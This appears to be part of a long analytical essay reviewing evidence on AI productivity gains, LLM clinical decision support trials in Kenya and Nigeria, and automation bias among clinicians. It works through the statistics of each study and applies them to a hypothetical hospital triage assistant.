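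Other recent evidence points to real gains. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning. *modelling variation in the metr uplift study*, a reanalysis of the first trial, reports a growing feeling that AI now speeds developers up by at least 50%, and describes a repeat of METR's original measurements as unlikely now that AI is so widespread.

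### Locating the mistake

The METR trials measured how much developers overestimated the time AI saved them, but not whether they overestimated how long the work takes without AI or underestimated how long it takes with it. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that separates these two errors.

The researchers wrote 24 small tasks that anyone could finish in under five minutes, in easy and harder versions. Examples are adding 27 and 56, finding a spelling mistake, and writing a thank-you message. A sample of 600 Americans read descriptions of tasks and predicted how long each would take them alone and with AI help. A second, largely separate sample of 1,001 did the tasks while a hidden timer ran. The researchers randomly assigned some of them to work alone and others to use a chatbot running on GPT-4o. Those with the chatbot had to prompt it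 at least once per task.

| | Predicted | Actual |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time alone | 99.0 seconds | 93.7 seconds |
| Time with AI | 43.3 seconds | 86.2 seconds |
| Time saved by AI | 55.7 seconds | 7.5 seconds |

Write t for an actual average time and t̂ for a predicted one. The error in the predicted saving then splits into two parts:

(t̂<sub>alone</sub> − t̂<sub>AI</sub>) − (t<sub>alone</sub> − t<sub>AI</sub>) = (t̂<sub>alone</sub> − t<sub>alone</sub>) + (t<sub>AI</sub> − t̂<sub>AI</sub>)

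On these figures, nearly nine tenths of the 48.2-second error (42.9 seconds) came from misjudging how long the work took with AI. The other 5.3 seconds came from misjudging how long it took without AI, and could be chance. The measured saving of 7.5 seconds could also be chance, and on the easy versions AI made people about 10 seconds slower.

People using AI spent an average of 48.7 seconds producing a prompt and 37.6 seconds on the reply. In 41% of cases they just copied the instructions into the chat window. People predicting the time with AI seem to have thought mostly about the answer appearing and little about typing the prompt and reading the reply. That time belongs in C, the running cost in the deployment rule. A manager makes the same mistake by counting the seconds a triage assistant takes to respond but not the time a nurse spends describing the patient to it.

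General optimism about receiving help does not explain the result. When participants imagined help from a highly intelligent fellow participant, they expected to save only about 11 seconds.

Using the chatbot did not correct the illusion either. In another of the paper's experiments, 592 people first did two tasks alone, did two tasks with AI, or filled out a personality questionnaire. They then did two easy tasks and could choose whether to use AI. Those who had started with AI chose it 44.5% of the time, compared with 27.7% for those who had started alone. Those who had started with AI were also less inclined to agree that working alone was faster, although people who chose AI took about seven seconds longer on average than people who did not.

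Yu and colleagues suggest that people lack a vivid picture of working with AI because it is new to them. That may be right for the public, but it fits METR's developers badly. They typically had tens to hundreds of hours of experience with LLMs, and their estimate of the time saved fell only from 24% to 20% over the trial. A better explanation for both groups seems to be that people rarely find out how long the alternative would have taken. AI may also make work feel easier, and easier work may feel shorter. Some of METR's developers did find working with AI less effortful, but Yu and colleagues' evidence is mixed. People told to use AI reported less mental effort than people working alone, while people who chose to use it reported slightly more.

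The experiment's tasks were very different from work in an emergency department. A chat window is a poor tool for adding two numbers, the participants had little reason to hurry, and the researchers made them use AI on tasks that many would have done in their heads. On longer tasks, the fixed time spent typing and reading matters less, and AI could easily save a lot of time. The experiment supports the narrower claim that people can know their own speed quite accurately and still misjudge how much AI will improve it.

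### What workers and executives report

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 software engineers, researchers, academics, founders and other technical workers. The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast. METR also asked in several ways how much more *valuable* AI had made their work, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

METR itself doubts the size of these figures. Only about 2% of the people it emailed replied, and those who did may have been unusually keen on AI. Two of the questions about value should have produced roughly equivalent answers but did not. METR also examined seven people who had reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures. It could inspect public work by two of them, and judged that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff reported smaller gains than any other group. METR tentatively suggests that they lowered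 their estimates because they knew about the first trial, though they may have lowered them too far.

Respondents also looked back to March 2025, when the first METR trial was under way, and their median estimate was that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3. This does not directly contradict the trial, which studied different people and used a different measure. But the trial's 16 developers believed AI was saving them time when it was not, and the 349 similar people surveyed could have made the same error.

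Such surveys already inform judgments about risk. METR (2026) reviewed a section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and concluded that a survey of model use provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because it is hard to get accurate answers to questions like these. The concern was that AI might be dangerously accelerating AI research, so an error in either direction would matter.

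Executives see much smaller benefits from AI than technical workers do. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI* (2026). About 70% of their firms used AI, but over 80% reported no effect on productivity or employment in the previous three years. The executives forecast that AI would raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years.

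The executives' forecast gives little support to the idea that managers in general overestimate AI. Most of the executives have not yet seen the gain they expect, which could reflect optimism that survives disappointment. But 1.4% over three years is small compared with the gains in the experiments, and the tools have improved enormously since the period the executives were looking back on, so the forecast may turn out to be too low. The average can still hide particular managers who do overestimate AI, and they may be the first to deploy it.

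Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, found that executives reported larger productivity gains from AI than their other answers implied. The researchers asked nearly 750 financial executives in the United States how much AI had raised output per worker in 2025, and the average answer was 1.8%. They also asked how much AI had changed revenue and employment. Subtracting the change in employment from the change in revenue gives an implied gain of only 0.6%. For 2026, the executives expected a gain of 3.0%, but their forecasts for revenue and employment implied 1.8%.

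The paper calls these "perceived" and "measured" gains, but the 0.6% comes from the same executives' estimates of how AI affected revenue and staffing, not from company accounts. The gap shows that their answers are inconsistent. They may be overestimating AI's effect on productivity or underestimating its effect on revenue.

### Could the missing gains be real?

People who report larger gains from AI than the results show may be right, because revenue doesn't capture every improvement. If a firm's AI makes its service better but competition keeps its prices down, customers benefit while revenue per worker hardly changes. Baslandze and colleagues think such improvements in quality explain part of the gap between reported and measured gains. This is even more true of a welfare office, which sells nothing and so has no revenue that could show whether it treats claimants better.

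Unmeasured gains in quality are a weaker explanation for METR's first trial. Becker and colleagues found that the code was about equally good with and without AI, and it went through the same review before it was added to the project. In the second trial, though, some developers reported differences in quality, such as in how many tests they wrote.

Some of the disagreement comes from asking about speed when the thing that matters is value. METR (2026), in *Task Substitution and Uplift*, explains why the two come apart. AI makes some tasks cheaper than others, so people do more of the cheap ones. There are then three ways to state the gain: the time AI saves on the tasks people did before they had it, the time it saves on the tasks they do now, and the increase in the value of what they produce. For someone who divides their time sensibly, and under some simplifying assumptions,

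gain on old tasks ≤ gain in value ≤ gain on new tasks

A hypothetical engineer splits an eight-hour day evenly between documents, which take an hour each, and pieces of code, which take five hours each. AI cuts the time for each piece of code to an hour but doesn't speed up the documents. The engineer used to finish four documents and 0.8 of a piece of code a day, and now finishes four of each. With AI, the old day's work would take 4.8 hours instead of eight, a gain of 67%. Without AI, the new day's work would take 24 hours instead of eight, a gain of 200%. If the value of a day's work is the square root of the product of the two counts, it rises by 124%.

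Looking back over that day, an engineer can truthfully say that AI tripled the speed of the work, though the value of the work little more than doubled. METR's survey shows the same pattern, with a median of three times for speed and at most two times for value. The most extreme cases are what METR calls "Cadillac tasks", which people do only because AI has made them easy. For example, nobody on a hospital ward would write ten-page discharge summaries by hand, but a ward that starts producing them with AI could report an immense saving over handwriting them.

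The same substitution can inflate estimates that rely on usage records. In 2025, Tamkin and McCrory estimated that the chatbot Claude raises productivity across the economy by about 17%. They estimated that Claude cuts the time a task takes by 80%, a fivefold speed-up, and multiplied the natural logarithm of 5 by 0.11, since people regularly use Claude for 11% of work. METR thinks the result is probably too high because the fivefold speed-up applies to the particular requests people bring to Claude, while the 11% covers whole categories of work. For example, a translator who finishes one paragraph five times faster does not finish every kind of document five times faster.

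Substitution cannot make the beliefs of the developers in the first trial accurate, because they listed their tasks before the random assignment. METR's inequality also assumes that people know how much AI speeds up each task, and the trial gives reason to doubt that they do. Someone who overestimates the speed-up will shift time towards tasks where AI helps little.

Baslandze and colleagues put the most stress on delay. Workers may become more productive this year, while the firm may not earn more from it until next year. They point out that the average perceived gain for 2025 and the average implied gain for 2026 are both about 1.8%. The match is suggestive, but the 2026 figure was a forecast by the executives whose judgment is in question, although their forecasts of ordinary sales growth have been accurate. If the delay is one year, the implied gain for 2027 should rise to about 3%, the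 gain that executives expected to perceive in 2026, and later surveys can check whether it does.

Some gains may never arrive. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) used records of 300 million work events at 718 firms to compare firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. The tools raised coding productivity, but software output rose by less. With AI agents, the obstacle was code review, in which a colleague checks each change before the firm uses it. Reviews took longer, and a larger share of the changes needed revision. Even if programmers in such a firm are right that they write code faster, their manager would be wrong to expect the firm to release software faster by the same amount.

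A triage nurse who honestly reports in a questionnaire that an AI assistant speeds up her work can mislead a hospital into thinking that patients are treated sooner. If only one doctor is on duty at night and the assistant lets the nurse assess patients twice as fast, patients may see the nurse sooner but then wait longer for the doctor.

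## Does AI advice to clinicians improve patients' health?

Hospitals want to know whether an AI tool will make their patients healthier, but few studies measure that. A nurse's speed and her opinion of the tool are only proxies for it. Penda Health, a network of affordable primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya, is unusual because researchers there evaluated the same AI tool twice in 2025. The first study mainly counted errors in clinicians' notes, and the second mainly tracked what happened to patients.

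Most Penda patients see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma in medicine instead of a doctor's degree. The tool, AI Consult, works inside the software where the officer records the visit. Each time the officer finishes a section, such as the symptoms or the diagnosis, GPT-4o checks the record so far and returns a colour. Green means no concerns. Yellow marks a moderate concern the officer can open or ignore. Red shows a warning the officer must acknowledge before continuing. The officer still makes every decision. Penda chose GPT-4o partly for its speed, because officers find it awkward to reverse a decision they have already explained to the patient.

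### Fewer errors in the notes

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) compared 39,849 visits to 15 Penda clinics between January and April 2025. Penda had randomly given AI Consult to half the officers at each clinic. A panel of 108 physicians read the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had AI. After Penda finished adjusting the tool, officers with AI made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than officers without it. All 36 officers with AI who answered a survey said it improved their care, and 75% called the improvement substantial. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

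Korom and colleagues estimated that across Penda's 400,000 visits a year, AI Consult would prevent diagnostic errors in 22,000 and treatment errors in 29,000. Most of these errors probably do little harm that anyone could observe soon afterwards. The paper's figures imply that the physicians found a treatment error in about 57% of visits without AI. Yet when Penda phoned patients about a week later, only 4.3% of those treated without AI said they were not feeling better. Many patients had infections that usually clear up even after mediocre care.

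Among patients treated with AI, 3.8% were not feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance. Only about 39% of patients answered the call, and their answers are an imperfect guide to the quality of care. Patients who received inappropriate medicines from the officer were less likely to seek care elsewhere than those who received only appropriate ones (7.9% against 12.3%), perhaps because they got the medicine they wanted. A tool that leads officers to prescribe fewer unnecessary antibiotics could therefore improve care but disappoint patients.

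### No clear difference for patients

The second study began four days after the first ended. Agweyu and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult, and analysed outcomes for 9,347 patients over 14 days. Research assistants phoned the patients on days 3 and 14 without knowing which officers had AI Consult. Treatment counted as a failure if a patient returned with unresolved symptoms, unexpectedly needed emergency or higher-level care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or death. Six Kenyan family physicians decided which cases met this definition.

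Treatment failed slightly more often with AI (102 of 4,693 patients, or 2.2%) than without it (94 of 4,654, or 2.0%). But after adjusting for differences between clinics and between officers, the researchers estimated that AI lowered the odds of failure by 23% (adjusted odds ratio 0.77, 95% interval 0.55 to 1.08). The interval includes 1, which means no difference, so the reduction could be due to chance.

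Agweyu and colleagues do not discuss why the two figures point in opposite directions, but the likely reason is that the two groups of patients were distributed differently across clinics. The researchers randomized only 103 officers, so the clinics were unevenly split between the groups. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group but only 9% of those in the group without AI, while the Pipeline clinic supplied 2% and 13%, respectively. If failures were more common at the clinics with more AI users, AI would look worse than it was.

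A made-up example with two clinics gives almost the same overall rates as the trial:

| | Failures without AI | Failures with AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clinic A | 80 of 2,000 (4%) | 120 of 4,000 (3%) |
| Clinic B | 40 of 4,000 (1%) | 15 of 2,000 (0.75%) |
| Both clinics | 120 of 6,000 (2%) | 135 of 6,000 (2.25%) |

AI cuts failures by a quarter in each clinic, but the total is higher with AI because most patients in the AI group attend clinic A, where failures are common. The adjusted figure is the better guide because it compares patients within the same clinic. Still, the trial recorded only 196 failures, and when an adjustment can reverse the direction of a result, the data contain little information about the effect.

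The trial's estimates favoured AI at 14 of the 16 clinics, but these are not 14 separate pieces of evidence, because the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average of all of them.

### Why a modest benefit is still possible

Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%. The first study suggests that a halving was unlikely. If every treatment failure came from a treatment error, and AI Consult prevented harmful errors as often as harmless ones, preventing 13% of errors would reduce the failure rate from 2.0% to about 1.7%. Across Penda's 400,000 visits a year, that would be about 1,000 fewer failures, compared with the 29,000 fewer treatment errors in the first study. The true effect could be larger if AI Consult prevents dangerous errors more often than trivial ones, as its red alerts are meant to do.

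So the two studies do not contradict each other. The trial's central estimate is 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to 1 more. A large benefit is unlikely, but a small one is quite possible. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, said in Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

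GPT-4o cost about 4 cents per patient, so even a small benefit may justify using it. If it prevents 5 failures per 1,000 patients, each prevented failure costs about $8 in model fees. Officers with AI also prescribed antibiotics costing about 15 cents less per patient, although the researchers had not planned that comparison. These figures exclude the cost of software, training and the officers' time. In the first study, the median visit took 16.4 minutes with AI and 13.0 without, a difference that would matter a great deal in a crowded clinic. In the trial, the median was 11 minutes in both groups.

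The trial may also have missed some benefits. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, told Michigan Public about a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. She thought he had a cold, but an alert from AI Consult prompted her to check his heart because it was beating too fast. She heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. Without the alert, she said, the child would have gone home. His cold would probably have cleared up within 14 days, and his parents might have told a research assistant that he was fine, so the trial could have counted the visit as a success with or without the alert.

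The trial might understate the benefit for other reasons. Officers with and without AI worked in the same clinics and could share what they learned. Some officers in the group without AI had probably used the tool in the first study, which may have taught them to avoid common mistakes. Penda also audits its officers' work and gives them regular feedback, so the tool might help more in clinics with weaker supervision.

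### Better notes and unheeded alerts

The trial found no clear effect on patients' health, but the six physicians who reviewed 2,000 visits more often judged the diagnosis appropriate, the treatment plan appropriate and the notes comprehensive when the officer had AI. The odds of a better rating were about 70% higher on each of the three.

Some of this improvement may be in how the notes were written. The software let officers copy AI Consult's suggestions into their notes, so the physicians may sometimes have been grading text generated by GPT-4o. The researchers found no clear improvement in the particular decisions they checked, such as whether officers prescribed the right antibiotics or diagnosed high blood pressure, but some of those comparisons covered too few patients to rule out an improvement.

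Public accounts of the trial made the result sound better than the raw counts do. NIHR Birmingham BRC, a research centre involved in the work, headlined its press release *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026), though the first sentence added that patient outcomes did not change significantly. Michigan Public reported a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. Listeners could not tell from that adjusted figure that the group with AI had more failures in the raw counts.

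Agweyu and colleagues also asked the six physicians to review 1,000 red alerts. The physicians judged the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 cases, and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42. Officers followed the advice fully in only 195 cases, partly in 573, and not at all in 232. The physicians considered the officer's response unjustified in 716 cases.

If the physicians were right, officers' reluctance to act on good advice limited the benefit more than bad advice did. In that case, replacing GPT-4o with a newer model might help less than a buyer would expect. But the physicians had not examined the patients, and an officer who ignored an alert may have had a good, unrecorded reason.

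The first study supports the idea that ignored alerts were a problem. In its opening weeks, officers with AI left about as many red alerts unresolved as officers without it, for whom the tool ran in the background without showing its alerts. Penda then recruited enthusiastic colleagues to coach the others, and told each officer how often they left alerts unresolved compared with their peers. Among officers with AI, the share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell to 20%, compared with 40% in the group without AI. Treatment errors were 4% lower with AI before the coaching, a difference that could be chance, and 13% lower after it. Penda also made the software faster during this time, so coaching may not explain all of the improvement. Still, a hospital that buys a triage assistant but skips the coaching should not expect a 13% reduction in treatment errors.

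### Two plans for the same patient

A study in Nigeria gives more reason to be cautious about improvements that reviewers see in notes. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) tested an LLM at two private clinics in the city of Kano. Its users were community health extension workers, who train for three years, mainly in outreach and basic care, but are often the only clinicians in understaffed public clinics.

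Each of 660 patients first saw a health worker, who wrote a plan with a diagnosis, tests and prescriptions. An LLM gave feedback on the plan, and the health worker wrote a revised one. The patient then saw a physician, who started from scratch and provided the actual treatment. Research staff offered extra tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anaemia to patients with relevant symptoms. Finally, the physician compared the health worker's two plans without being told which one came after the feedback.

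This design removes the problem that complicated the Penda trial, because both plans concern the same patient and come from the same health worker. If anything, it favours the AI, since anyone might improve a plan by reviewing it. Its weakness is that it measures the quality of the plans and does not directly measure recovery, because nobody received the care in either plan.

The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients, their diagnoses for 41% and their tests for 33%. For 95% of patients, they reported that the LLM had helped them provide better care. Abaluck and colleagues then judged the plans in four ways.

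Physicians who had examined the patient found at least one error in 64% of the original plans. After the feedback, the share fell by only about one percentage point, which could be chance. Health workers left out medicines and care instructions slightly less often, but they ordered more tests that the physicians considered useless. The worst plans may have become rarer, by about one in a hundred. If that drop is real, it matters, because a few terrible plans can account for much of the harm.

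The revised plans were hardly any closer to what the physician had decided independently. For example, 81% of the original plans contained a prescription that the physician had not made, and the feedback lowered this share by about one percentage point.

**Laboratory tests.** Health workers ordered about 30 fewer malaria tests after the LLM's feedback, and nearly all the dropped tests were unnecessary. But they ordered 27 more anaemia tests, which found one case. The researchers' broad testing of patients with symptoms found anaemia much more often, so the feedback was not directing tests to the right patients. The 15 extra tests for urinary tract infection also found one case, which might be worth it at 50 cents a test. Overall, patients would have been no more likely to get the right treatment for these three conditions.

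**Academic physicians reading the notes.** Three physicians from a university and a teaching hospital in Kano reviewed the plans for 59 patients, with two of them reading each case. They saw a clear improvement. Here are the changes after AI feedback, in percentage points, as the two kinds of physician judged them for the same 59 patients:

| Share of plans with | Academic physicians | Physicians who had examined the patient |
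| --- | --- | --- |
| Any error | −15.8 | −3.6 |
| Risk of short-term harm | −12.5 | −5.0 |
| Risk of long-term harm | −8.4 | −6.5 |

The changes in the first column are unlikely to be due to chance, but all of those in the second could be. With so few patients, some of the difference between the columns could also be due to chance, and for long-term harm the columns barely differ. The researchers chose these 59 patients because the on-site physician had rated the original plan as very harmful or had seen a big change between the plans, so the figures do not describe patients in general.

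### Why notes can flatter the advice

An LLM that gives feedback on a clinician's plan can compare it only with the clinician's notes. A reviewer who reads the notes later makes much the same comparison. If the advice makes the plan fit the notes better, the reviewer will see an improvement, even if the notes are wrong about the patient's illness.

Suppose a woman tells a health worker that she has a fever and a headache, but not that it hurts to urinate. The LLM suggests adding a malaria test and more detailed instructions about fever to the health worker's plan. A reviewer who sees only the health worker's notes would probably prefer the revised plan. A physician who asked her a few more questions would recognise a urinary infection and see that both plans miss it.

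A reviewer may also mistake better notes for better care. An officer who asks about allergies but doesn't record the answer looks the same on paper as one who never asked. In the first Penda study, the largest improvement was in taking the patient's history, where errors fell by 32%. This is also where it is hardest to tell whether officers did more or only wrote more down. By the end of that study, the typical note was 600 characters long with AI and 490 without. When OpenAI's own models graded the notes, the measured reduction in treatment errors was about 20%, compared with 13% when physicians graded them. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that the difference may have arisen because an LLM had also helped to shape the notes.

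Missing information does not fully explain the disagreement in Kano, because the academic physicians could also read the on-site physician's notes and the test results. Abaluck and colleagues reviewed the cases and traced much of the disagreement to patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The LLM often recommended treating it, even though its instructions described high blood pressure as a low priority. The academic physicians gave the revised plans much more credit for this than the on-site physicians, who gave them little.

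Either group of physicians could be right. The academic physicians had more training and may have understood the long-term risks better. The on-site physicians had met the patients and may have doubted that someone who came in with a sore knee would take blood pressure pills for years. If that doubt was correct, the notes made the advice look more useful than it was. Following the patients for several years would have shown which group was right if they had received the care in the health workers' plans, but they never did.

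Reading notes does not always produce a higher estimate of improvement. Abaluck and colleagues also had GPT-5 judge the plans' risk of harm, and it found as little improvement as the on-site physicians had. But GPT-5 rated 96% of the original plans as ones that could cause short-term harm, so its ratings may be too severe to show moderate improvements.

### Why health workers kept unhelpful advice

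Many organisations rely on a person to reject an AI's bad suggestions. Abaluck and colleagues examined how well this worked by using GPT-5 to sort the LLM's recommendations. The LLM recommended an average of 3.8 changes per patient, although it was told to be brief. About 53% of these would have moved the plan closer to the physician's, 35% would have moved it further away, and the rest did not clearly do either.

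Health workers followed about a third of the recommendations. The paper's counts show how often they followed each kind:

| Subject of the recommendation | Followed if it moved the plan closer to the physician's | Followed if it moved the plan further away |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prescriptions | 52% | 35% |
| Laboratory tests | 48% | 45% |
| Advice to the patient | 34% | 11% |
| History and examination | 24% | 23% |
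| All recommendations | 37% | 34% |

Health workers had some ability to recognise bad suggestions about medicines and advice, but almost no ability to recognise bad suggestions about tests. This makes sense because a health worker who could already tell which tired patients had anaemia would have less need for a test or an LLM. An unnecessary test may also seem harmless, while an unnecessary drug is more obviously risky. Health workers also had little suspicion of the LLM's advice, since 17 of the 19 who answered a final survey said they trusted it.

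Health workers also rarely reported errors. After seeing each patient, they could report a mistake by the LLM, but had to explain it in writing. They did so for 0.5% of patients. In the final survey, which required no explanation, 56% of them said that the feedback had contained errors. A hospital that monitored its triage assistant by counting nurses' error reports could easily underestimate how often the assistant was wrong.

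Better information would have helped only slightly. The researchers replaced the health worker's description of each patient's symptoms with the on-site physician's, then asked the LLM for feedback on the same plan again. Its recommendations about tests improved, but it still made more than one recommendation per patient that would have moved the plan away from the physician's own plan.

The physician's plan is a reasonable but imperfect standard. Physicians failed to order a test for 45 of the 49 patients who turned out to have anaemia, so some recommendations that moved a health worker's plan away from the physician's may have been good. (Trials that deliberately plant wrong advice avoid this problem.) The study also covered only 21 health workers, two clinics and one set of instructions to the LLM. Different instructions or a newer model might produce fewer and better recommendations.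 The health workers knew that researchers were watching and that their plans would not affect anyone's care, so they may have behaved differently from clinicians under pressure from a full waiting room.

### Other tests of AI advice

Physicians can also fail to benefit from a capable model. In 2024, Goh and colleagues published a randomized trial in which physicians worked through written cases with or without access to GPT-4, which is now far behind the best models. GPT-4 alone did better than the physicians, but physicians with access to it did not do significantly better than those without it. Toma and Yusupov (2026), in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, cite randomized evidence that access to an LLM did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning in some settings.

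Bean and colleagues found a larger gap between model and user among members of the public, who often left out symptoms. Trained health workers should describe patients better, yet the Kano study found only small gains. Giving the model the right facts is therefore unlikely to be enough.

Reviews of advice from other kinds of AI in primary care have found the same difference between process and outcomes. *Real-World Effectiveness of AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support in Primary Care* (Jain, Wu and Wang, 2026) examined ten studies published by the end of 2025 and describes none of them as testing an LLM. Some tools helped clinicians find disease. When an AI read heart tracings, clinicians newly diagnosed a weak heart in 2.1% of patients, compared with 1.6% without it. An AI that searched medical records for signs of dementia increased diagnoses only when clinics combined it with a patient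 questionnaire. Only two of the trials measured outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as how well people with muscle and joint pain could function. Neither found a benefit, and on one such measure patients did better with usual care. Two trials are too few to support a general conclusion, and some trials in other parts of medicine have found clear benefits.

This pattern is older than LLMs. Naye, Ouellet and colleagues (2026) note in *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care* that conventional software for advising clinicians produces small to moderate improvements in prescribing and test ordering, but small and inconsistent improvements in patients' health. In their own review of 11 AI studies, the benefits were more consistent for workflow than for patients.

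The review also found that researchers had paid even less attention to harm. Only two of the 11 studies had prespecified safety outcomes, and none reported how often clinicians agreed with the AI or overrode it. A clinic using these studies to decide whether to deploy a similar tool would have at best a rough idea of B and almost no idea of H.

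## Do people catch the AI's mistakes?

The health workers in Kano followed an LLM's bad recommendations almost as often as its good ones, so the hospital's managers might be wrong to expect the nurse to overrule the triage assistant every time it picks the wrong urgency level, which happens in 5 cases out of 100. If she always did, those mistakes would take a little of her time and harm nobody, and H in the deployment rule would be close to zero.

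Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when other evidence shows it is wrong. It produces two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, as when the assistant rates a heart attack as indigestion and the nurse sends the patient to the waiting room. In an error of omission, a person overlooks a problem because the machine did not flag it. Psychologists first studied both in aviation. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), 80 students flew a basic flight simulator. Half of them had a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended what to do (Aviation Today, 2000). The computer was very reliable but not perfect, and the students without it did better. *Automation*, a report on the same line of research, adds that the computer modestly improved performance on events where it did not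 fail. The students who had it did worse overall because of the few events where it failed.

### Twenty-seven radiologists and a simulated AI

In the best-known medical experiment, reported in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists sorted 50 mammograms into the standard categories that guide a patient's next steps. A screen suggested a category for each one. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated the product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

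| Readers | Average experience with mammograms | Correct when the advice was right | Correct when the advice was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 11 inexperienced | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 5 very experienced | 11 years | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Inexperienced mammogram readers rated the AI's accuracy at a median of 9 out of 10 and their own skill at 2, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*. The AI's suggestions were right in 38 of the 50 cases.

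These drops are very large, but they don't show how much harm the advice did, because nobody in the experiment read mammograms without it. Even when the advice was right, readers chose a different category about one time in five, so they would surely have misjudged some of the 12 mammograms without any advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, also points out that a system in clinical use would err much less often than 12 times in 40, and that no patient depended on the readings.

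A smaller experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, did include unaided readings. Nine readers looked for bulging arteries in 20 brain scans, once with AI and once without. On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers called 63% unremarkable without AI but only 23% with it. Very experienced readers called 63% unremarkable both times. With three readers in each group, this is weak evidence that experience gives complete protection, but it does show that the effect in the mammography experiment is not universal.

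### What the errors do to the average

Let a be the share of cases in which the AI is right, r a person's accuracy when its advice is right, and w their accuracy when its advice is wrong. Then

accuracy with AI = a·r + (1 − a)·w

For an AI that is right 90% of the time, the mammography figures give

- inexperienced readers: 0.9 × 79.7% + 0.1 × 19.8% = 73.7%
- very experienced readers: 0.9 × 82.3% + 0.1 × 45.5% = 78.6%

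Somebody who ignored the AI's errors would expect 79.7% for the beginners, which is 6 points too high, and 82.3% for the experts, which is almost 4 points too high. The calculation assumes that readers would treat an AI that errs in 10% of cases the same way they treated one that erred in 30%. They would probably trust it more, which would raise r and lower w.

To know whether the AI helps at all, one also needs the person's accuracy without it, u. The AI raises accuracy only if

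a > (u − w) / (r − w)

To help the inexperienced radiologists, an AI has to be right in 84% of cases if they would have scored 70% alone, and in 92% if they would have scored 75%. An AI that is right 90% of the time would therefore be useful if their unaided score was 70% and harmful if it was 75%, and the experiment doesn't show which score is correct. A hospital that pilots its triage assistant without first recording how well the nurses do alone will likewise be unable to tell whether the assistant helps them.

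### When the machine stays silent

Most experiments on automation bias deliberately give people wrong suggestions, but an AI can also mislead people by suggesting nothing. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that they also looked at these cancers less often and for less time when they had the AI.

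The study is small, and the researchers deliberately filled the test set with AI errors, so its results don't show what happens in ordinary screening, where a large randomized trial in Sweden found more cancers with AI than without. But unlike the mammography experiment, it includes a comparison with people working without AI. It also examines a kind of error that an organisation would have trouble detecting. A hospital can count how often nurses overrule the triage assistant, but that count excludes cases where the assistant fails to flag a patient and the nurse doesn't notice either.

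### Wrong advice from language models

LLMs might make the problem worse, since their explanations are fluent whether or not they are right. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested this with 44 physicians in Pakistan. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For a random half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

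Physicians who saw error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who saw the planted errors scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points, with an interval from 8 to 20. These averages include three cases in which both groups saw good advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the physicians who saw the errors scored about 62% on the three cases that contained them.

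The formula gives a much less alarming result with 62% than with the radiologists' figures. If one recommendation in ten were wrong instead of one in two, the average score would be about 82.6%, only 2 points below the score with perfect advice. But again, everyone in the trial used the AI, so it compares flawed advice with flawless advice, not with a physician working without the AI.

Sánchez cites an experiment in which wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about as much when they believed it came from a human expert as when they believed it came from an AI.

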